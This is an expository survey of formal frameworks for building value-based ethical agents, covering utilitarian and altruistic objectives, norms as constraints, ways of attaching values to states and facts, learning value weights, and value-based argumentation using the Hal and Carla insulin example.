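# Formal frameworks for designing agents with altruistic or utilitarian goals

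## What a value-based agent is, and what utilitarian and altruistic goals require

Machine ethics is a field between computer science and moral philosophy whose researchers try to build machines that treat people in morally acceptable ways. Some of them use logic and formal argumentation. They specify, in a language a computer can process, what an agent should pursue or respect, and the agent works out its choices from this specification. Two of the goals a designer might specify concern the good of others. A utilitarian agent picks the action with the greatest total welfare (how well the lives of people and other beings go), counting itself and everyone else equally. An altruistic agent gives weight to the welfare of others for their sake, possibly more than to its own. The two goals often recommend the same act, but in some situations they differ, and then two thoroughgoing altruists can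 end up worse off than two egoists.

### Agents, values and utilities

In this literature, an agent represents the possible states of the world, the actions it can take and their outcomes, and chooses among those actions. Bench-Capon (2019), in *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems*, builds a small example from the fable of the ant and the grasshopper. Each state records whether the agent is alive, how much food it has, and whether it is summer or winter. In summer the agent can either work to build up a stock of food or play. If it plays, it has no food in winter and must ask a worker for some, and it dies if the worker refuses. A worker with a surplus can feast on it or give it away. The agent represents its situation entirely as a diagram of these states, with an arrow for each action.

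To turn this into an agent that judges actions by their results, the designer adds an evaluation function, which scores the states and the steps between them, and a search procedure, which generates and compares the consequences of each option, as in a chess program. Bench-Capon thinks such an agent would quite probably identify consequences better than a person does if the diagram is complete and reliable, which it seldom is outside games. If the grasshopper turns out to have a gun, for example, an ant that still reasons from the old diagram will refuse to give it food and get shot. On this account, the designer does the moral thinking, and the agent only has to behave in a way people would consider ethical in a human being.

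Designers can use values or utilities to describe what makes one outcome better than another. A value is something an agent cares about, such as fairness or safety, that an action can promote or demote. *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics* (Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek, 2024) treats values as abstract objects that express concepts like freedom or security. It records separately the weight each agent places on each value, so two agents can recognise the same values but differ over their importance. The weights also serve as thresholds that facts must meet. A utility, by contrast, is a number that represents how good an outcome is, for one person or overall. In CORE Econ's *Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, an agent chooses whichever of two feasible outcomes has the higher utility.

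In the fable, play promotes the value of pleasure, work demotes it, and giving food away promotes the life of another agent. To choose between these actions, the agent also needs a value order, which ranks life against pleasure. A utility function can also determine the choice, but its final score doesn't show how the agent traded one value against another. Bench-Capon gives the example of a chess player whose team needs a win. The player can take a safe draw or play on in a position that loses against best play. If a value-based agent takes the draw, we can see from its stored arguments that it ranked its own record above the good of the team. An agent with a complicated evaluation function can report only that it maximised expected utility, which explains the move but doesn't excuse it. This argument is based on the agents' design rather than an experiment, and it assumes that the value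 order actually drives the choice.

### Why write values down

A designer can also leave values implicit. Moor's classification of machines separates implicit ethical agents from explicit ones. An autopilot is an implicit ethical agent because its engineers built it to bring passengers home safely, but its software contains no ethics. An explicit ethical agent has normative premises in its program and uses them to make decisions. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the field, describes the classification as helpful as a first indication, but philosophically unclear and no guide to technical differences.

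Most learning systems sit nearer the implicit end. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to maximise a reward signal, which van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) describe in *Acceptable Misalignment* as a proxy for the task. If the proxy omits something people care about, nothing requires the system to respect it. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) counts a poorly or incompletely defined objective function as a standard case of misalignment. Nallur (2020) points out in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* that even when a system learns, someone must still design its ethical utility function and express it in terms of things the system can observe.

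Values that a system absorbs from training data may also change with the setting. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) compares how four mainstream language models answer multiple-choice questions with how they act as agents on matched tasks in which values conflict. The resulting value profiles can differ meaningfully, so a designer who infers a model's values from its answers may be wrong about how it will act. This is a reason to distrust implicit values, but it does not show that explicit ones would be more reliable.

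Explicit values also cause problems. Nallur describes a robot for which Vanderelst and Winfield coded Asimov's three laws of robotics as penalties. Every few seconds, a prediction module simulated the results of each planned action. Any result that broke a law received a negative utility, with the largest penalty for harm to a human. The robot worked, but Nallur calls its ethics extremely fragile because a single typing error in the utility code could reverse its priorities. Van Lier and colleagues raise the more general problem that someone must have the authority to choose the values. They add that a short list leaves much to interpretation, while a long one may contain conflicts. Values also change over time and may be too complex to encode fully. They conclude that full alignment is impossible and that designers should aim to make the remaining failures acceptable.

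A mixed approach combines hand-coding with training. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that starts from a list of value labels that matter in a domain. It then separately learns how well each thing in the domain accords with each value and how much each agent prefers one value to another. A single reward function would mix the two, but when they are separate, a designer who finds the agent behaving badly can investigate whether it misunderstood a value such as safety or ranked it too low.

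### The parts of utilitarianism

Philosophers usually divide utilitarianism into several elements, and *Types of Utilitarianism*, a chapter of an online textbook, identifies four. Consequentialism is the view that only the value of the outcome ultimately matters, so a broken promise counts against an act only through its effects. Welfarism is the view that an outcome's value depends wholly on the welfare of the individuals in it, so inequality or a ruined landscape matters only to the extent that it makes someone's life worse. Impartiality means that a given amount of welfare is equally valuable whoever has it. Aggregationism means that the agent adds up these amounts of welfare.

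An agent can be consequentialist without being utilitarian. Wyner and colleagues offer their framework as a form of consequentialism, but their agent seeks to satisfy its own preferences among many values, and those values need not concern welfare or count everyone equally. Utilitarianism also requires summing welfare, which commits the agent to trade-offs that many people reject. If preventing enough mild headaches adds up to more welfare than saving one life, the agent must prevent the headaches. Harsanyi's theorem gives conditions under which some such sum is unavoidable. *Consequentialism*, the entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, divides classic utilitarianism into eleven claims and notes that most pairs of them are logically independent. A designer can therefore keep some and drop others, but has to decide on each.

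Several of these decisions give the theory its named variants:

| Choice | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent evaluates | Act utilitarianism: the consequences of each individual act | Rule utilitarianism: the consequences of general acceptance of a rule, which then governs the act |
| What welfare consists in | Hedonistic: pleasure and the absence of pain | Preference: getting what one prefers |
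| How much is required | Maximising: only the best available option is right | Satisficing: any option that produces enough welfare is right |

Act and rule utilitarianism can require different actions, as in the case of a surgeon who could secretly kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. In some versions of the case, the killing maximises welfare. A rule permitting it probably would not, because doctors make mistakes and patients who knew of the rule would stay away from hospitals. Tolmeijer and colleagues surveyed 48 ethical machines and report that nearly all the consequentialist ones apply the principle to individual acts rather than to rules.

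Nozick's experience machine illustrates the difference between hedonistic and preference utilitarianism. The machine makes its users feel that they have friends and achievements when they have neither. An agent whose goal is people's pleasure would have reason to plug them in, but an agent whose goal is to satisfy their preferences would not if they prefer real friends.

The last row of the table matters when someone can choose to save nobody, 999 people at great personal sacrifice, or 1,000 people at slightly greater sacrifice. Under a maximising theory, the first two options are both wrong. The second can be acceptable under a satisficing theory, but saving the thousandth person then becomes optional.

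Most utilitarian philosophers treat the principle of utility as a criterion of rightness, meaning a standard for what makes an act right. They advise people not to calculate welfare before each decision, because people will often miscalculate. An agent that runs its evaluation function over every option uses the principle as a decision procedure instead, so it takes on the risk of error that these philosophers wanted people to avoid.

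### How altruism differs

*Altruism*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines an altruistic act as one motivated by a desire to benefit someone else for that person's sake. The act need not involve any sacrifice. For example, a person who is too ill to use a theatre ticket and returns it so that somebody else can go acts from pure altruism. For a program, the nearest equivalent to a motive is the structure of its objective. An agent is altruistic if its objective includes another's welfare as an end in itself, and not merely as a means to a better result for the agent.

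A small example shows how far this is from utilitarianism. Two agents, A and B, each decide whether to give the other something. Giving lowers the giver's payoff by 3 and raises the recipient's by 2. Each cell of the table lists A's payoff first, then B's.

| | B gives | B keeps |
|---|---|---|
| A gives | −1, −1 | −3, 2 |
| A keeps | 2, −3 | 0, 0 |

An agent that maximises only the other agent's payoff will give, because giving raises that payoff by 2 whatever the other agent does. Two such agents each lose 3 and receive 2, so each ends at −1. Two selfish agents keep what they have, and each ends at 0. A utilitarian agent also keeps what it has, because each gift lowers the total by 1.

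Now suppose an agent maximises its own payoff plus *w* times the other's. Giving changes this sum by −3 + 2*w*, so the agent gives only if *w* exceeds 1.5, meaning it cares about the other more than one and a half times as much as about itself. A selfish agent has *w* = 0. A utilitarian has *w* = 1 and gives exactly when the recipient gains more than the giver loses. If the gift brought the recipient 4 instead of 2, a utilitarian would give, a selfish agent still would not, and two utilitarians would each end at +1. An agent with *w* below 1 passes up some gifts that would raise total welfare, and an agent with *w* above 1 makes some gifts that lower it.

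Heckathorn (1996), in *The Dynamics and Dilemmas of Collective Action*, calls a game with the first set of payoffs the altruist's dilemma. A prisoner's dilemma becomes an altruist's dilemma when the good that people produce by cooperating becomes worth less than what they contribute. His example is his extended family, whose senior members decided that the adults were spending too much on holiday presents for one another, so each adult began drawing one name from a hat and buying only for that person. *Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games* (2024) finds that altruism can also lower total welfare in large populations whose members choose between two strategies, even when everyone is altruistic. This cannot happen when the welfare function is concave, meaning that each further shift of people towards one strategy adds less welfare than the shift before, or takes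 more away.

The instruction "make the agent altruistic" is therefore incomplete, because it does not specify the weight *w* or the people to whom it applies. Human altruists, for example, often favour people they feel attached to. The utilitarian instruction specifies both the weight and the people, but the designer must still measure everyone's welfare on one scale.

### Norms as constraints, values as objectives

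Whichever goal the designer picks, the agent will usually also have rules to obey. Sileno and Zurek (2026), in *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs*, propose an architecture that handles these rules, called norms, separately from values. A norm makes an action obligatory, permitted or forbidden in a given state. An action either complies with a norm or does not, so the architecture treats norms as constraints to satisfy. It treats values as objectives to optimise because they can be met to different degrees.

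The norms together mark out an acceptable region *AR*, a set of pairs (*s*, *a*) of a state and an action. Under a permissive default the region contains everything that no norm forbids; under a restrictive default it contains only what some norm expressly permits or requires. A function *v*(*s*, *a*) gives the degree to which action *a* in state *s* promotes a value. The agent then chooses

$$a^*(s) = \underset{a \in A}{\arg\max}\; v(s,a) \quad \text{subject to } (s,a) \in AR,$$

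that is, the action with the highest value among those that the norms allow. If the norms allow nothing in some state, they conflict, and the agent must relax one of them before it can act.

Familiar kinds of agent are special cases. A purely consequentialist agent has no constraints, so its acceptable region contains every action in every state. A purely deontic agent, which only follows rules, has no objective, so *v* is zero throughout and any compliant action will do. Sileno and Zurek note that a designer can rewrite a consequentialist agent as a deontic one, with some loss. A maximising agent becomes one that is obliged to take the best action in each state, and a satisficing agent becomes one that is prohibited from taking actions whose value falls below a minimum.

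The giving example fits this scheme. If *v* is the change in total welfare, keeping scores 0 and giving scores −1, so an unconstrained agent keeps. If the agent has promised the gift and a norm obliges it to honour promises, the acceptable region contains only giving, so it gives. If *v* is instead the recipient's payoff, the agent is a pure altruist, and a norm forbidding gifts that reduce total welfare would restrain it. A badly drawn region can exclude the best actions along with the worst, so Sileno and Zurek treat assessing the norms themselves as a continuing task.

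The formalism is presented as a sketch and leaves the hardest quantities unspecified. When several values are at stake, the agent combines them into one score with an aggregation function, perhaps a weighted sum, but the architecture does not specify which function to use. It also assumes that a value such as privacy already has a number for every state and action.

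## How values are attached to states, facts and actions

Before an agent can pursue a value such as privacy, its designer must tie the value to something in the agent's model of the world. Researchers do this in three main ways. Some label each step from one state to the next as good or bad for a value. Some score single facts and set a minimum score for each value. Others give every outcome a number. The choice affects which situations the agent can tell apart and how much the designer has to specify.

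### Labels on the steps between states

An action-based alternating transition system is a model of several agents who change the world together. Nawab, Bench-Capon and Dunne, in *A Methodology for Action-Selection using Value-Based Argumentation*, use a version that includes values. Its main parts are:

- a finite set *Q* of states, each of which makes certain facts true, with one state as the starting point;
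- a set of agents, each with its own actions and values;
- a precondition for each action, which gives the states where an agent can perform it;
- a transition function τ(*q*, *j*), which gives the state that follows when the agents perform the joint action *j* in state *q*;
- a valuation function δ(*q*, *q*′, *v*), which labels the step from *q* to *q*′ with + if it promotes value *v*, − if it demotes it, and = if it does neither.

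A joint action combines the actions of all the agents involved, so no single agent fully controls which state comes next.

In their worked example, the head of a university department must decide which students to send to conferences, with a budget of 3 units. Students 1 and 3 want to attend a nearby conference that costs 1 unit per student, and student 2 wants to attend another that costs 2. Student 2 has written a paper, and student 3 has been to a conference before. Five rules generate the labels. Sending a student promotes that student's happiness, and also the student's experience if the student has not been to a conference before. It promotes publication if the student has written a paper, and the department's esteem if the student has both written a paper and been to a conference before. A student who has written a paper but is not sent loses happiness.

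| First step | Promotes | Demotes |
|---|---|---|
| Send student 1 | Happiness and experience of student 1 | Happiness of student 2 |
| Send student 2 | Happiness and experience of student 2; publication | Nothing |
| Send student 3 | Happiness of student 3 | Happiness of student 2 |
| Ask student 3 for a paper, which she writes | Nothing | Nothing |

Each label covers only one step. Once student 3 has a paper, sending her promotes both publication and esteem, but the earlier request that she write it is not credited with promoting either. Sending student 1 counts against the happiness of student 2, although the 2 units left over would still pay for student 2's trip. An agent that compared labels one step at a time would therefore undervalue preparation and count some losses that it could still prevent. Nawab and colleagues include later gains as objections when the agent argues about what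 to do. The result of the request also depends on student 3, and nothing changes if she fails to write the paper.

The valuation function takes two states as input and ignores the action that connects them. If the head could get the paper by encouragement or by threats, and both led to the same state, both methods would have the same labels. To distinguish them, the designer would have to include in the state description a fact about whether threats were used. Wyner and colleagues object that a label applies to whole states, so it is unclear which facts in them promote or demote the value. The department's five rules give reasons, but they are not part of the formal definition.

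### Thresholds on single facts

Wyner and colleagues attach values to facts instead, in a system they call value-based formal reasoning. Each agent has a threshold *t*(*v*) for each value *v*, and a score *s*(*v*, *p*) for how well each fact *p* does on that value. The agent accepts the facts in the set

$$\{\,p : \text{there is no value } v \text{ with } s(v,p) < t(v)\,\}.$$

A fact must reach the threshold on every value. The designer can enter "?" where a value is irrelevant to a fact. No comparison with "?" is true, so a "?" never causes a fact to fail.

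Suppose an agent has two values, Q and P, such as privacy and law enforcement. Its threshold is 1 for Q and 2 for P.

| Fact | Score on Q (needs 1) | Score on P (needs 2) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p*1 | 2 | 1 | Fails on P |
| *p*2 | 2 | 2 | Accepted |
| *p*3 | 3 | 2 | Accepted |
| *p*4 | 1 | 3 | Accepted |

A surplus on one value does not make up for a shortfall on another. A fact that scored 3 on Q and 1 on P would also fail, even though its total equals that of *p*2. (The paper's text describes Q as the more demanding value, but its numbers and program give P the higher threshold. With the thresholds swapped, *p*1 would pass and *p*4 would fail.) A more important value has a higher threshold, but the agent never has to rank privacy against law enforcement, because it requires enough of both.

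Wyner and colleagues turn accepted facts into behaviour by restricting STRIPS, a classic planning system that searches for a sequence of actions leading from an initial state to a goal. STRIPS describes each action as an operator with four lists: facts that must be true beforehand, facts that must be false beforehand, facts the action makes true, and facts it makes false. All other facts stay the same. Under the restriction, an operator may make a fact true only if the agent accepts that fact.

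In their example the agent starts with *p*1 and *p*2 true and wants *p*4. The designer has written four operators:

- O1 needs *p*1 and *p*2, adds *p*3 and removes *p*1.
- O2 needs *p*2 and adds *p*3.
- O3 needs *p*3 and adds *p*4.
- O3′ needs *p*3 and adds both *p*1 and *p*4.

The restriction excludes O3′ because it introduces *p*1, which leaves two plans. O1 followed by O3 ends with *p*2, *p*3 and *p*4, all of which the agent accepts. O2 followed by O3 also reaches the goal, but neither operator removes *p*1, which was true in the initial state, so the plan ends with all four facts true. A small program in the logic language Prolog returned these two plans, and no others when the researchers added O3′.

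A stricter version requires each operator to remove any unacceptable fact among its own preconditions. This does not get rid of *p*1 either, because O2 and O3 do not list *p*1 as a precondition and so satisfy the rule without removing it.

### Whether the filter models satisficing

Wyner and colleagues describe the result as a model of satisficing consequentialism. The planner does satisfice, since its thresholds set a standard of "good enough" and it does not maximise anything, but their own example shows that the filter does not evaluate consequences. The planner allows O2 followed by O3 but forbids O2 followed by O3′. Since *p*1 is true from the start, both plans pass through exactly the same states. O3′ would have brought *p*1 about if it had been absent, but that is a fact about the action and makes no difference to what happens here.

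The filter has two further gaps. First, it checks the facts an operator adds but not those it removes. If a model contains the fact "the patient is alive" but no separate fact "the patient is dead", an operator that kills the patient passes because it only deletes a fact. Second, a fact marked "?" always passes, so the filter accepts side effects that nobody thought to assess.

The thresholds also apply to individual facts, whereas a satisficing consequentialist asks whether an outcome as a whole is good enough. An operator that saved a thousand lives would be excluded if it also introduced one fact slightly below one threshold. This makes the filter closer to a set of prohibitions, and Wyner and colleagues call it a constraint on the available actions. In Sileno and Zurek's architecture, it would help define the acceptable region but would not supply the objective.

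STRIPS already allows a closer match, because a goal can list facts that must be false at the end as well as facts that must be true. In the example, the list of forbidden facts is empty. If the designer added *p*1 to it and dropped the restriction on operators, the planner would reject every plan that ends with *p*1 true, including those that use O3′, and keep O1 followed by O3. To deal with harmful deletions, the designer could list facts that must still be true at the end, such as that the patient is alive. The agent would then judge plans by whether their final states meet a minimum standard.

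### Numbers on outcomes

A designer can also give each outcome a number. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a choice between two car routes. The route through the city is quick but burns more fuel, and scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability. The highway scores −2.1 and −1.2. An agent that gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability computes

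$$2(-1.8) + (-2.0) = -5.6 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 2(-2.1) + (-1.2) = -5.4,$$

and takes the highway. It does so even though efficiency has the greater weight and the highway is slower, because the saving in fuel outweighs the loss of time. An agent that simply ranked efficiency first would drive through the city. So would an agent with a threshold of −2.0 on both values, which would reject the highway for missing the efficiency threshold by 0.1, however much fuel it saved.

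These sums depend on the units of measurement. If the designer measured fuel in units twice as large, the sustainability scores would halve to −1.0 and −0.6. With the same weights, the city would then score −4.6 and the highway −4.8, so the agent would switch from the highway to the city. The instruction "efficiency matters twice as much as sustainability" is therefore incomplete unless the scales are also specified.

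The three approaches differ in how they handle satiation, the point at which more of something stops being better. One beer may make a person happier, while eight bring a hangover. Labelled transitions can express this if each state records the number of beers, because the designer can then label the first beer +, the second = and the eighth −. Wyner and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they argue that labelled transitions cannot express satiation because they do not show when a value has reached a sufficient level. The labels do not, however, follow from any level of happiness or measure how much each beer adds. With thresholds, the agent can accept "has drunk one beer" and reject "has drunk eight", but it has no preference between two facts that both pass. A utility function expresses satiation most directly, because it can rise to a peak and then fall, but it must take the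 running total into account. If the designer sets a fixed reward per beer and adds the rewards up, eight beers count for eight times as much as one.

The starting state matters most for labels. Moving to a modest flat promotes comfort for someone who has been sleeping rough and demotes it for someone leaving a mansion. A utility on outcomes gives the flat the same score for both people, unless the description of the outcome includes the past, but the agent can still calculate the change by subtracting the starting state's score from the flat's. With thresholds, the flat's score is also fixed, and the starting state matters because facts carry over from it.

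A ranking of outcomes is enough to produce labels. In *Arguing About Preferences And Decisions*, Van der Weide, Dignum and colleagues label a step + if the second state ranks above the first for a given value, − if it ranks below, and neutral if they rank equally. Labels do not always yield a ranking, however, because the definition of the transition system allows a designer to label the steps from *a* to *b*, from *b* to *c* and from *c* back to *a* all as +. An agent could then cycle through these states and improve at every step according to its labels, and no ranking or utility function would fit them.

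Labels also take the most work to write. As van der Weide and colleagues point out, *m* values and *n* states require *m* × *n*² entries. A model with 2 values and 10 true-or-false facts has 1,024 states, so it needs more than 2 million labels, compared with 1,024 numbers for a single utility function. General rules reduce this work, as the five rules do for the conference example. The threshold approach needs only 2 thresholds and 20 scores because it scores each fact separately. But publication depends on a student both having a paper and attending, so the designer would have to add the combined fact "student 2 attends with a paper" and score that too.

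### What a value means

In any approach, someone must decide why living downtown counts as fun or why a rota counts as fair. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 research articles in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*. They note that guidelines for AI too often describe values in non-specific language, which leaves developers to interpret them.

Van der Weide and colleagues treat a value as an ordering of outcomes and break it down until each part depends on one attribute that the agent can look up. In their example, two agents who want to buy houses both care about fun. For the first, fun means having people around, so it ranks neighbourhoods by how central they are, with downtown first, then the village, then the suburb. For the second, fun means being close to nature. Breaking the value down lets the agents see that they agree about the importance of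 fun but disagree about what it consists of. If fun were only a label, they could only repeat that living downtown does or does not promote it.

The same breakdown lets an agent explain its minimum standards. The first agent wants at least 60 square metres, the size of its present house, and will pay at most $200,000, the most it can borrow. Van der Weide and colleagues suggest that a level may count as satisfactory because it improves on the present situation, on doing nothing or on what others achieve, or because the agent has an obligation to reach it. They don't say how to choose among these grounds. The threshold approach doesn't explain how to choose a threshold either, since it takes every threshold as given.

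Orderings rank attribute values but don't measure the distance between them. If the first agent cares more about cost than about being central, it will prefer a suburban house to one downtown that costs only $1 more. Van der Weide and colleagues acknowledge this result and suggest adding distances between attribute values, which would bring their approach closer to the numerical one.

Osman and d'Inverno (2024), in *A Computational Framework for Human Values*, represent the meaning of a value as a network, with abstract concepts at the top and properties a computer can check at the bottom. Each node has an importance, which ranges from −1 to 1 in their examples. Their main case is uHelp, an app for finding help with everyday tasks. A community of single mothers understood fairness as balanced give and take, because they wanted to avoid members who only asked for help. That definition did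 not suit a community of volunteers supporting older people, because the older people mostly ask for help without giving any. There, fairness meant sharing the work evenly among the volunteers.

To measure how well a community's behaviour fits its values, Osman and d'Inverno multiply the degree to which it satisfies each property by that property's importance, and then average the results. Suppose a community satisfies the give-and-take property to degree 0.5 and the shared-work property to degree 0.9, with importances of 1 and 0.5. Its alignment is

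$$\frac{1 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.9}{2} = 0.475.$$

The formula divides by the number of properties rather than by their total importance, so a community that fully satisfied both properties would score only 0.75. Adding a property of little importance can therefore lower the score of a community that satisfies every property.

The give-and-take property also shows how easily a precise definition can be wrong. Its verbal description requires that people not ask for more help than they offer, but the printed formula requires the number of requests divided by the number of offers to be greater than 1, and the degree of satisfaction rises with this ratio. A member who asks for help ten times and offers it once therefore scores higher than one who does the reverse. An agent that promoted fairness by this definition would encourage the behaviour the mothers wanted to prevent. Because the definition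 is explicit, a reader can find the mistake and reverse the inequality.

### Learning values from comparisons and behaviour

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use examples to learn first what each value means (its scores) and then how much an agent cares about it (its weight). They use a multi-objective Markov decision process, a model of states, actions and transition probabilities with a separate reward for each value. A trajectory is a sequence of states and the actions taken in them. Its alignment *A* with a value is the sum of that value's rewards over the trajectory, and the agent maximises a weighted sum of these alignments.

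The training data for the first stage consist of pairs of trajectories, τ and τ′, with a number *y* between 0 and 1 that represents how much better τ does on the value:

$$y = \frac{\exp A(\tau)}{\exp A(\tau) + \exp A(\tau')}.$$

A tie gives 0.5. A neural network learns rewards that reproduce these numbers. The method needs degrees of alignment as well as a ranking of trajectories because the agent will later trade one value against another. If the training fits the data perfectly and a chain of comparisons links all the trajectories, the learned alignments differ from the true ones only by a constant, which cancels out when the agent compares two trajectories.

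The second stage uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the rewards that would explain observed behaviour. The algorithm adjusts the weights until a simulated agent takes each action in each state as often as the observed agent does. Behaviour alone would be a poor guide in the first stage, because if someone always picks *a* over *b* and *c*, their choices don't show how *b* compares with *c*.

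The researchers tested the method in two simulations, Firefighters and Roadworld, and ran each experiment ten times. Firefighters has 1,200 states and 7 actions, and sets professionalism against proximity, which here means saving as many lives as possible even under hard conditions. Roadworld uses 714 road segments from Shanghai and three values: sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The training data for each value contained 10,000 comparisons in Firefighters and 7,000 in Roadworld. The last column of the table shows how often the learned system correctly predicted the preference between a random pair of trajectories.

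| Simulation | True weights | Learned weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters (professionalism, proximity) | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.401, 0.601 | 99.3% |
| Roadworld (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.335, 0.351, 0.314 | 98.3% |
| Roadworld | 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | 97.8% |
| Roadworld | 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% |

In Firefighters, every learned weight was within 0.002 of the true one. In Roadworld, the simulated agents chose the same routes as the originals, apart from ties, but some of the learned weights were wrong. For the agent in the last row, the true weight on sustainability was zero, but the algorithm learned a weight of 0.148. Fuel use and travel time tend to rise and fall together on these roads, so different weights can lead to the same routes. The error would mislead anyone who read the weights as a description of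 what a driver cares about. It could also change the agent's behaviour on roads where the quickest route was not the most economical.

These results come from nearly ideal data. The simulation computed each *y* from the true rewards, whereas people would have to estimate it, perhaps by rating trajectories on a scale. For the second stage, the researchers used the agents' complete policies, which specify how they act in every state, rather than a sample of observed trips. The method also assumes that agents act mainly on their values, that a weighted sum captures how they combine those values, and that everyone understands each value in roughly the same way. The two uHelp communities would violate the last assumption because they use "fairness" for different things. A single reward function learned from both would blend the two meanings and might suit neither community.

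## How an agent argues for and against an action

After a designer attaches values to an agent's model, the agent still has to choose between actions that promote different values. In value-based argumentation, it constructs an argument for each action, looks for objections, and uses its ranking of values to decide which arguments to accept.

### The practical argument scheme

An argument scheme is a template for arguments whose conclusions stand until someone raises a good objection. Douglas Walton, a scholar of informal logic, proposed a simple scheme for action: the agent has goal G, doing A is enough to achieve G, so the agent ought to do A. Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Value-based Argumentation*, point out that this scheme has no link to values. An agent that finds a second way to achieve G has no reason to call it better or worse than A. Their own scheme has five parts:

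- the circumstances R that hold now;
- the action A;
- the new circumstances S that A would bring about;
- the goal G, which is the feature of S that the agent wants;
- the value V that achieving G promotes.

The agent should do A in R because this leads to S, which realises G, which promotes V.

Much of this literature uses the same test case. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and will die without some. Carla, also diabetic, keeps insulin in her house, which Hal does not have permission to enter. Hal's argument is that he has no insulin (R), so he should break in and take hers (A). He will then have insulin (S) and stay alive (G), which promotes the value of life (V). The scheme separates S from G because the new circumstances also include things Hal does not want, such as the damage to Carla's property.

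An opponent can challenge any part of such an argument. Atkinson and Bench-Capon list seventeen critical questions, which fall into five groups:

| Target | Questions |
|---|---|
| Facts | Are the circumstances as described? Would the action have the stated consequences? Would these bring about the goal? Could other agents act so that a different state results? |
| Link between goal and value | Does the goal promote the value? |
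| Alternatives | Is there another way to bring about the same consequences? The same goal? The same value? |
| Side effects and lost opportunities | Would the action also demote the same value? Demote another value? Promote another value? Rule out a different action that would promote another value? |
| Representation | Are the circumstances possible? The action? The consequences? Can the agent realise the goal? Is the value a legitimate one? |

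In *Agent Decision Making Using Argumentation About Actions*, Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney use a coarser division into beliefs about what is the case, desires about what should be the case, and the language and logic of the argument. Agents can settle a disagreement about facts by checking them, but settling a disagreement about what matters most requires a choice.

### From questions to attacks

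The agent turns a question into an objection by running a test on its model. In a transition system with value labels, suppose the argument is that joint action *j* leads from state *q* to state *q*′ and promotes *v*. The agent can object to the stated consequences if τ(*q*, *j*) is not *q*′, and to the claim that the transition promotes *v* if δ(*q*, *q*′, *v*) is not +. It can object to a side effect if δ(*q*, *q*′, *w*) is − for some other value *w*. Each objection is a new argument, which usually has its own value and which other agents can challenge.

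Atkinson and colleagues also let objections differ in strength. Each agent assigns a proposition a certainty between −1 (definitely false) and 1 (definitely true). An agent can argue that a precondition is false if it believes so, or that the precondition may be false if it can assume the precondition holds but does not know that it does.

In the example of Hal and Carla, Carla objects that breaking in to take her insulin would have the side effect of demoting another value, property. She also objects that it would leave her without insulin and so endanger life, the value Hal appealed to. Hal knows that she has plenty, so he replies that she would not be left without it. Arguments about facts like this one have a special value, truth, which every agent must rank first because nobody can choose the facts. Hal's reply therefore defeats the objection about Carla's life. He answers the property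 objection by offering to replace the insulin, which also promotes property.

### Dung's argumentation frameworks

The agent now has a network of arguments and needs a rule for deciding which to accept. The usual starting point is a theory that Phan Minh Dung published in 1995. An argumentation framework is a pair (*X*, *R*), where *X* is a finite set of arguments and *R* is the set of pairs (*x*, *y*) such that *x* attacks *y*. The theory ignores what the arguments say and considers only the attacks. For a set *S* of arguments:

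- *S* is conflict-free if no argument in *S* attacks an argument in *S*.
- *S* defends an argument *x* if, for every *y* that attacks *x*, some argument in *S* attacks *y*.
- *S* is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.
- *S* is a preferred extension if it is admissible and no larger admissible set contains it.

A preferred extension is a position that an agent can hold consistently and defend against every attack. If *c* attacks *b* and *b* attacks *a*, the only preferred extension is {*a*, *c*}, because *c* defends *a*. If *a* and *b* attack each other, there are two, {*a*} and {*b*}, and the theory gives no reason to choose between them.

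Dunne and Bench-Capon, in *Complexity in Value-Based Argument Systems*, reduce the insulin case to four arguments:

| Argument | Value | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A: Hal should not take the insulin, because he may endanger Carla's life | Life | Nothing |
| B: Hal may take it, because otherwise he will die, whereas the threat to Carla is only potential | Life | A and D |
| C: Hal must not take it, because it is Carla's property | Property | B |
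| D: Hal must replace it once the emergency is over | Property | C |

B attacks D on the ground that Hal would be right to save his life even if he could not replace the insulin, so he cannot have a strict obligation to replace it. B, D and C now form a cycle, because D attacks C and C attacks B. No non-empty set of these arguments is admissible. For example, B needs D to defend it against C, but B attacks D. The only preferred extension is the empty set, so an agent that relied on Dung's theory alone would have no position.

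### Adding a value order

Bench-Capon, in *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, adds three things to Dung's pair: a set of values, a function *val* that assigns one value to each argument, and a value order ≻. An attack now succeeds, and counts as a defeat, only if it also survives the order:

$$x \text{ defeats } y \iff (x,y) \in R \ \text{ and not } \ val(y) \succ val(x).$$

An attack fails only when the attacked argument's value ranks above the attacking argument's, so attacks between arguments with the same value always succeed. The agent deletes the failed attacks and applies Dung's definitions to the remaining ones.

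Suppose the agent ranks life above property. C's attack on B fails, so nothing defeats B. B defeats A and D. With D defeated, nothing defeats C either, so the agent accepts B and C. This means Hal may take the insulin and has no obligation to replace it.

If the agent ranks property above life, B's attack on D fails. D then defeats C, the only threat to B, so B stands and defeats A. The agent accepts B and D, so Hal may take the insulin but must replace it.

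B survives under both orders, so Bench-Capon calls it objectively acceptable. C and D are subjectively acceptable because each survives under only one order, and A is indefensible because it survives under neither. He proves that in any three-argument cycle with two values, the argument whose value differs from the other two is objectively acceptable. If its value ranks higher, its attacker cannot defeat it. If its value ranks lower, it cannot defeat the argument it attacks, so that argument defeats the third one, which would otherwise have defeated it.

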